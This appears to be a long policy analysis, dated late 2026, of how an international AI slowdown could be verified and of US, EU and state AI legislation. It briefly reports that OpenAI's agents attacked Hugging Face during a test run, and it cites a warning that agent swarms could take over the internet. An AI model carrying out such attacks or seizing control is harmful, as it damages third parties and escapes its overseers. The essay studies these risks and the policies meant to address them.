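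Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. For AI, it usually starts with chips. Developers can spread a training run across several sites, so looking for one enormous building may not be enough. Chip production is more concentrated, with TSMC making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Using existing technology, inspectors could compare chip factories' output with what owners declare, then visit data centres to count the chips and check their serial numbers.

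But many chips have already left the factory, and recent experience with American export controls suggests that nobody has a complete list of them. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a report for the security research group C4ADS, uses Chinese government records and trade data to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably still reach China, including through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely make up almost half of China's AI compute. One supplier, the nominally Singaporean company Megaspeed, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

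This record shows that an initial count of chips could be badly wrong. It doesn't show that China would break a treaty it had signed, because China never agreed to those controls. Remote use is a separate problem, because a company in another country can use a chip that is where its owner says it is.

Chips that report their location would help. One method times a chip's reply to a coded message from a server in a known place, which gives the maximum distance between them. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia plans to require location checks for foreign companies that rent out its chips, but has given no start date. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to detect that a chip has moved from Malaysia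 to China, but not to identify the building it is in. Someone who extracted the secret key that a chip uses to sign its messages could also make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

Even a good count leaves some chips unaccounted for. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), *AI 2040* aims to track 98.5% of chips. If the total were equivalent to 20 million H100s, the untracked 1.5% would be the equivalent of 300,000. At the efficiency MIRI assumes, those chips could exceed its proposed limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about an hour.

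How much hidden chips matter depends on the agreement. Under Plan A, the declared projects would have about 66 times as much compute as all the hidden chips combined, so a secret project would struggle to catch up. Under a complete halt, a country that cheated could use the same chips to take the lead.

### Inspecting data centres

Satellites can already find and measure very large sites. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to study one of China's biggest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that the site has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI computing, but only about 7% as much compute as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

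The documents were as important as the pictures. A satellite can show buildings and cooling equipment, but not which chips are inside. Huawei's chips do less computing per watt than Nvidia's, so anyone who assumed the site used Nvidia chips would have overestimated its compute. Satellites also can't show whether a data centre is training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

Inspectors on site could find out much more. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which inspectors work alongside a company's staff. They would examine digital records and hardware and question employees about their research, as inspectors already do at banks and nuclear power plants. The article argues that this would make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide, and that governments could start with the tools they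 have.

This is probably right for a site that inspectors can enter freely. But free entry would let a rival's officials learn a great deal about valuable technology, and some of them might be spies. A government could restrict what inspectors see, which would give a cheating company somewhere to hide its work. Inspectors also need to know which sites to visit.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that countries could verify large data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and trust. But it distinguishes agreements that countries could check with existing hardware from those that would need major investment first.

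### Checking what the chips are doing

Switching chips off is the simplest way to be sure they aren't training a forbidden model, but it would also end the permitted uses, which many people rely on. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, explains that the technical tools aren't ready, so a treaty that paused training today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen, making a halt much less disruptive. That may matter as much to governments as greater certainty that the halt is being observed.

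Companies could start with ordinary records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose slowing AI by moving chips away from research that makes models more capable. In their example, that research takes 66% of a company's compute without pacing and 20% with it, while 51% goes to serving customers. Checking this would work as follows:

1. The company logs every job its chips run, including who started it, how long it took, and which model, code and data it used.
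2. People and AI systems sort the jobs by whether they help to make AI more capable. Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work.
3. Every two weeks, the company publishes the share of compute in each category. It also describes perhaps 30 projects that it says are not capabilities work, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use.
4. An outside auditor checks the figures.

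The random sample could be quite effective. If 10% of the supposedly harmless compute was really going to capabilities research, a sample of 30 projects would have a 96% chance of including at least one from that 10%. But somebody would still have to recognise from the project's description that it was capabilities research.

Dean and Larsen think the basic version is too easy to cheat, and that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities research might really be using 26%, almost a third more than it reported. They worry most about companies renting chips elsewhere and mislabelling capabilities research. Some customers also pay for a service that keeps no record of their conversations, so an auditor couldn't read them to check whether a "customer" was doing research for the company.

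Rival states need evidence that doesn't depend on a company's honesty or reveal its secrets. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They say the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. One type of proof requires a data centre to save a digital fingerprint of its work at regular intervals, so it can't change its account later without changing the fingerprints. An inspector picks a few intervals at random, repeats the calculations on a trusted computer and checks that the results match.

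In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong is optimistic about such methods. Dong argues that modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data, and that developers can keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. These techniques could prove that a record is authentic, but they would be less useful against a company that ran some of its chips without recording the work. Inspectors would also have to check that the recorded work accounted for all the computing the site could do.

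Inspectors can't judge a model's danger just from knowing what a company trained, which is a problem for any agreement that limits capabilities. Evaluations are still too weak to show how dangerous a model is, but MIRI notes that a slowdown might allow time to improve them.

### Finding covert projects

A project avoids all these checks if nobody knows it exists. But it still needs chips, electricity, cooling and skilled staff, and any of these could reveal it. It would probably be easiest to detect early on, while it was acquiring chips.

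Electricity use may reveal less about hidden clusters than people expect. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would use roughly 140 megawatts, which a large hydroelectric dam could supply without a conspicuous new grid connection. *AI 2040* considers a secret Chinese programme underneath such a dam and concludes that it would probably fail. But *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects, remain substantially uncertain, and think further work could improve the analysis a lot.

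People who know about a secret project may also expose it. MIRI recommends programmes to protect and encourage whistleblowers, which have exposed misconduct in other sensitive industries. If 1,000 people knew about a secret project and each had a 0.1% chance per year of reporting it, the chance of at least one report within a year would be about 63%. If each person's chance was 0.01%, it would be less than 10%. Nobody knows the right figure for a secret military project, and it is probably lower in a country where the police watch scientists closely. *AI 2040* expects better lie detectors to eventually make governments more confident, but governments can't rely on them now.

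Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* recommends combining technical checks with intelligence work, whistleblowers and audits, which is sensible because each method catches different mistakes. A project that obtained its chips before tracking began might still have to recruit well-known researchers, and spies might notice when those researchers stopped publishing. But small projects are harder to find by any of these methods, and better algorithms let small projects achieve more.

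Verification would be reliable for only a limited time. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* reports that the plan needs one to two years to develop its verification technology and assumes about ten years before people could build dangerous AI with compute that nobody can track. If better algorithms shortened that period to five years, governments that took two years to prepare would have three years of reliable verification.

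### One success and one failure in arms control

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is an encouraging precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors watched. For 13 years, each country also kept inspectors at the gates of a missile factory in the other. The two governments were hostile to each other, yet they accepted foreign officials at some of their most secret sites. The treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of building a banned missile, but by then it had held for about three decades.

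The Biological Weapons Convention went much worse. It banned biological weapons in the 1970s but included no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly expanding a programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Russia's president admitted the truth in 1992. Negotiators later drafted rules for inspections, but the United States rejected them in 2001, arguing that they would expose commercial and military secrets without reliably catching cheats.

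AI differs from both missiles and biological weapons. A banned missile is a violation wherever inspectors find it, but the same chip can run a medical tool or train a forbidden model. A thief can also copy a model, which is impossible with a missile. A few hidden missiles couldn't have decided a war, because both superpowers kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, but a single hidden AI project might be decisive if it reached superintelligence. Large training runs are much easier to spot than a biological laboratory, though, because they need rare chips and a lot of electricity. If the compute required keeps falling, AI training will become harder to spot too.

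*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that countries could reduce the foreseeable problems of checking AI agreements to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before, but only with substantial preparation. Engineers would have to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets. Governments would also need to start early with an incomplete inspection system and the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once leaders wanted to. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to try out its measurement methods.

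It is less clear that leaders would use such a system. Cankaya argues in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that people regard an AI arms race as inevitable partly because good verification doesn't exist. But he reports no clear consensus on how far working tools would change governments' decisions. The tools would matter most after a frightening accident, when leaders might want a deal within weeks. When anthrax escaped at Sverdlovsk, no foreign inspector had the right to visit the laboratory, and more than twenty years later governments still hadn't agreed on a right to inspect.

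## What governments could adopt and what they have adopted

Any policy to slow AI needs legal authority, a majority to pass a law where that authority is missing, and an agency with the staff and tools to run it. It also has to start before the danger arrives. After a frightening accident, leaders can act quickly only with powers they already have. A president can sign a voluntary accord within a day, but the accord doesn't let anyone stop a training run. A licensing law could allow that, but it needs votes in both houses of Congress and then months of hiring.

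The American government controls exports of advanced chips, but no federal law gives it clear authority to stop a domestic company from training a dangerous model. A treaty with China would need the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. A president can make less formal agreements without the Senate, but the next president can also withdraw from them without its consent.

| Position | Policy instruments | Status on 6 December 2026 |
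|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Treaty banning superintelligence; national bans | MIRI has drafted a treaty; Sanders and Casar have announced a bill; the British government has rejected a ban |
| Negotiated slowdown | US–China agreement with limits and inspections | The US has announced a dialogue and an incident channel, but no limits or inspections |
| Company commitments and national law | White House accord; state laws; EU AI Act; three federal proposals | The accord is voluntary; California's law and the EU's powers are in force; New York's law starts on 1 January 2027; no federal proposal is law |
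| National advantage and deterrence | Chip export controls; chip-control bills; sabotage | Export controls are in force, but smugglers evade them; the House passed one bill in January 2026; sabotage would probably be secret |
| Safety work without a deal | Research grants; voluntary testing of models | Under way without new laws |

### What existing laws can stop

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and its main duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. They have to publish and follow a safety framework, and send state officials summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but it can't block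 a model.

New York's RAISE Act is similar, with a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents and a new oversight office. The legislature's original version would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban. Illinois passed its own transparency law in 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in American states and abroad, that companies should adopt and publish safety frameworks. A state may learn through these laws that a model is dangerous, but it would need some other power to act on that information.

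The European Union has more power. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026) explains that since 2 August the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers affect sales in Europe much more than training in California. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the most alarming incidents of 2026 happened during tests. Some lawyers think the exemption means the law doesn't cover such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic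 as soon as that month, which may settle the question. A company might also accept losing European customers if it thought it was close to superintelligence.

### Three federal proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who tests the models and how much the government could stop.

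| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What the government could stop | Dangerous models, though the bill sets no binding federal safety standards | Release of any advanced model that lacks approval | Release of dangerous models, growth in capabilities beyond set bounds, and fully automated AI research |
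| Stage | Revised bill | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

The MONITOR Act would require a licence for an advanced model, so a slow regulator would delay its release. If the regulator had only a power to block models, they could reach the market before it acted. Hashim and colleagues add that MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, which suggests that the government has informal influence over releases beyond its legal powers.

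Approval before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test run. The SAFE AI Act would do more to prevent such an attack, since evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, although an accident can also happen during that testing. The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have a stronger claim for damages.

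The SAFE AI Act is also the first of these proposals to deal directly with the pace of AI development. The regulator could require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. Limits on inputs could include the cap on research compute that Lifland prefers to Amodei's capability thresholds. The regulator could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think amounts to a power to ban fully automated AI research. But the act would permit these limits without requiring them, so a regulator who didn't believe in slowing down could choose not to impose them.

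Other members of Congress have proposed narrower measures. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Someone would still need the authority to order them to do so. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Unlike the three proposals in the table, the draft would have overridden state AI laws.

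### Chip-control bills

Three bills in the US Congress would tighten controls on AI chips in different ways. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to rival states, much as it can with arms sales. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed the same month, would extend export controls to chips that foreign companies use over the internet. This would close the gap that lets Chinese companies rent chips they aren't allowed to buy.

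With these powers the government could stop a shipment or a rental contract, but not an American training run. They fit best with a strategy of keeping a national lead, though location checks would also help inspectors under a treaty. Both parties strongly support them, because politicians agree more easily on restraining China than on restraining American companies. Hashim and colleagues describe hearings in early December at which Republicans and Democrats attacked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over chips that may have reached China through Megaspeed.

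### Public opinion and the midterm elections

Most Americans are worried about AI. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026). In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, November 2026). A poll for Transformer, the newsletter that Hashim edits, found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown.

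In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and they take control in January 2027. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) predicts that AI will top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) argues that strong legislation has become much more likely. Groups funded by the AI industry did poorly in the campaign, while pro-safety groups did well. But apart from some local races and ballot measures, AI didn't seem to determine how people voted.

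That is one reason public concern doesn't lead directly to legislation. People can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and then vote on prices or immigration. Candidates who campaigned on AI talked about lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, so Congress could address many voters' complaints without addressing superintelligence. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) includes bills on fraudulent advertising and digital impersonation, which compete for the same committees' time.

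People who agree that AI is moving too fast may disagree about the remedy. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

Much of that dispute was about preemption. The draft would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal law is useful only if it replaces the states' rules, because a patchwork of them is costly and confusing. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted by ArcaMax, had opposed this part of the June draft, saying that a national standard "should protect at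 least as much as it preempts". Congress has sided with the states so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and none of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws.

Leaving state laws alone may cost Republican votes. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that one aim of the first FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, was to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. Obernolte has not signed on to the revised version, although Trahan says they are still talking. However, Maloy, also a Republican, supports the SAFE AI Act partly because it "leaves room for Utah and other states", according to Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).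 Maloy's support alone doesn't show how other Republicans would vote.

Procedure is another obstacle. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Support from both parties doesn't guarantee a vote either. That month, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders to schedule a vote on their AI bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Under the Senate's long-standing rules, most bills need 60 of its 100 votes to get past determined opponents.

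Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The new majority will probably be friendlier to these bills, which makes the lapse less important. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, is in line to lead it. She has published six principles for governing frontier AI in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), and Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) identifies government testing as a main theme. But President Trump could veto any bill Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

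### The Trump administration's response

The Trump administration has become more interested in AI risk but has not accepted the case for slowing down. It spent 2025 fighting state AI laws, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in officials' statements beginning in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to find and exploit security flaws.

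When AI company leaders called for a slowdown in September, Trump resisted. ABC News listed his resistance among the main obstacles, along with the profit motive and the White House's fear of losing its edge over China. Later that month, Trump signed the voluntary accord with six companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that set the accord's December deadlines, according to Stan. Putting an intelligence official in charge suggests that the White House sees advanced AI largely as a security matter. That view could make officials take loss of control seriously, or make them more eager to stay ahead.

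Before the accord, Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that pledges need to be backed by law. Schiff welcomes independent monitors inside AI companies but wants Congress to make them mandatory at every company, and cites social media as an industry that Congress left to regulate itself.

### Who would do the testing

A government's power to block dangerous models depends on how well it can test them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposed rule that models must pass an assessment before release. The rule would be effective only to the extent that the Commerce Department's testing centre had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The institute adds that, with only about five frontier companies to cover, government assessors might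 be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry, which does not yet exist.

Supporters of private testing think the government would fall behind. Andrew Freedman, who runs the group Fathom, told Capitol Releases that AI moves faster than any law and that a competitive market of verifiers would adapt better than fixed rules. But competition also lets companies shop for the most lenient verifier, unless the government assigns verifiers or punishes those that miss dangers.

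Government testers may face political pressure. The Commerce Department's centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is supposed to be independent, but its staff report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary would decide whether a company could release its main product. An administration could use that power to favour a friendly company or punish a critic, and even an honest decision would look suspect if the White House was involved in the tests. Amodei has asked for safeguards against political favouritism for this reason. Fixed terms for the centre's director and a duty to publish the centre's findings would help, and Congress could add both to any of the three proposals.

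### Diplomacy at the UN and with China

AI dominated the opening week of the UN General Assembly in September. Aguirre recounts that 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, issued a declaration on keeping humans in control of AI. António Guterres, the outgoing secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing". President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The next day Altman and Amodei, along with Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for testing models.

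The declaration shows that concern has spread well beyond campaigners, but its 22 countries are about a ninth of the UN's members, and it didn't commit them to stop anything. Aguirre asked every country to go further by licensing AI companies, making executives criminally liable for serious harm, halting recursive self-improvement, and barring companies from the market if they can't meet basic safety requirements. Medium-sized countries could bar companies from their markets without American consent, and a large group of them acting together would put real pressure on companies that need customers abroad.

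Talks between the United States and China matter more for a slowdown. At a summit in September, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The channel could keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, though it can't limit what they build. Officials who already know each other can also negotiate faster in a crisis.

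Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific, describing an agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

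The lack of a written text is a step back from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons and both governments included this in their published accounts. Inspectors can't check compliance with unwritten terms, though an unwritten promise can be sincere, and leaders sometimes keep early understandings vague so that officials can fill them in later. Nothing published from either meeting mentions a limit on training, a count of chips or a right to visit a data centre, all of which Plan A and MIRI's treaty need. The talks make a slowdown deal slightly easier to imagine, but they don't make its hardest terms any more likely.

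### Whether a law would start in time

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. On 12 September 2026, Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, which means between 12 March and 12 September 2027. *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) led with the earlier date.

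| Act becomes law | Emergency orders available | Most other measures start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January 2027, when the new Congress opens | Before the period begins | July 2028, almost 10 months after it ends |
| 1 July 2027 | During the period | January 2029, almost 16 months after it ends |
| 1 January 2028 | Almost 4 months after it ends | July 2029, almost 22 months after it ends |

The first row is a best case that no real bill could achieve. For the delayed measures to start by 12 September 2027, Congress would have had to pass the act by March 2026, six months before Amodei published his warning.

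If Amodei's timetable is right, only the emergency power could take effect soon enough to matter, and it would be hard to use well by itself. The commerce secretary would need to know that a model was dangerous before ordering a halt, but the evaluators who could determine this would arrive with the delayed measures. Until then, the government would have to rely on incident reports under state laws, auditors hired by companies under the accord, and whatever companies chose to disclose. A better version of the act would introduce incident reporting and evaluator access sooner and leave the detailed safety standards until later.

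Other laws suggest that this is possible. California's SB 53 took effect three months after the governor signed it, because it mostly requires companies to publish and report what they already know. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began two years later. By that standard, 18 months is fairly quick for a regime that needs new rules and trained staff. If Congress shortened the delay without funding the staff, the act might take effect before anyone could run it.

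Amodei's warning may turn out to be wrong. If Erdil's median date of 2040 for full automation is closer to the truth, an 18-month delay makes little difference. But delay is harmful if Amodei is right and gains relatively little if he isn't, so the case for starting the simplest measures early holds under either forecast.

### Modest first laws and stronger later ones

Some people think weak early laws lead to stronger ones, while others fear that they use up the political will for anything better. Amodei made the first argument in June, when he explained why Anthropic had supported the state transparency laws. He said that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed them. Disclosure laws would keep options open and produce the evidence that later lawmakers needed. By June he thought the risks were clear enough to justify mandatory testing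 and a power to block models, as with aircraft. He also worried that governments' early steps were at least a year behind the technology.

The history of the Commerce Department's testing centre supports this view. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, mainly to run voluntary tests. It survived a change of president and has since changed its name and purpose. The SAFE AI Act would now give it power over the pace of AI development. Without the centre, Congress would have to create a new agency for this.

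The federal bills have also quickly become stronger. The Great American AI Act of June included a voluntary federal testing programme, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the core of that draft became the FRONTIER Act in only seven weeks. By December there were proposals to license models and limit the growth of their capabilities. The earlier drafts didn't prevent these stronger proposals, but it is hard to know how much they contributed, because the summer's attack on Hugging Face and the warnings from company leaders probably explain much of the change.

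The best evidence for the opposite view is what lawmakers gave up to get a modest bill passed. New York's RAISE Act lost its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models before it became law. Bullock called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. If the act's three-year limit on the states had begun in January 2027, the limit would have lasted until 2030, well past the period that worries Amodei. Voluntary measures carry a similar risk because the White House can point to its accord as proof that a law is unnecessary.

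California's experience fits both accounts. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. A year later he signed SB 53, a weaker bill. Someone who distrusts small steps can say that California settled for disclosure and has not returned to the stronger rule. But Lieu and his Republican colleague Nathaniel Moran have now proposed the shutdown requirement for the whole country.

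These cases suggest that a law's weakness alone does little lasting damage, because lawmakers can strengthen the law after the next incident. A law that stops states from acting is harder to fix, because Congress would have to repeal part of it before states could do better. People who want a ban or a long slowdown can therefore support an incident-reporting law with little risk to their larger aims, if it leaves states free to act and gives a public agency something to build on.
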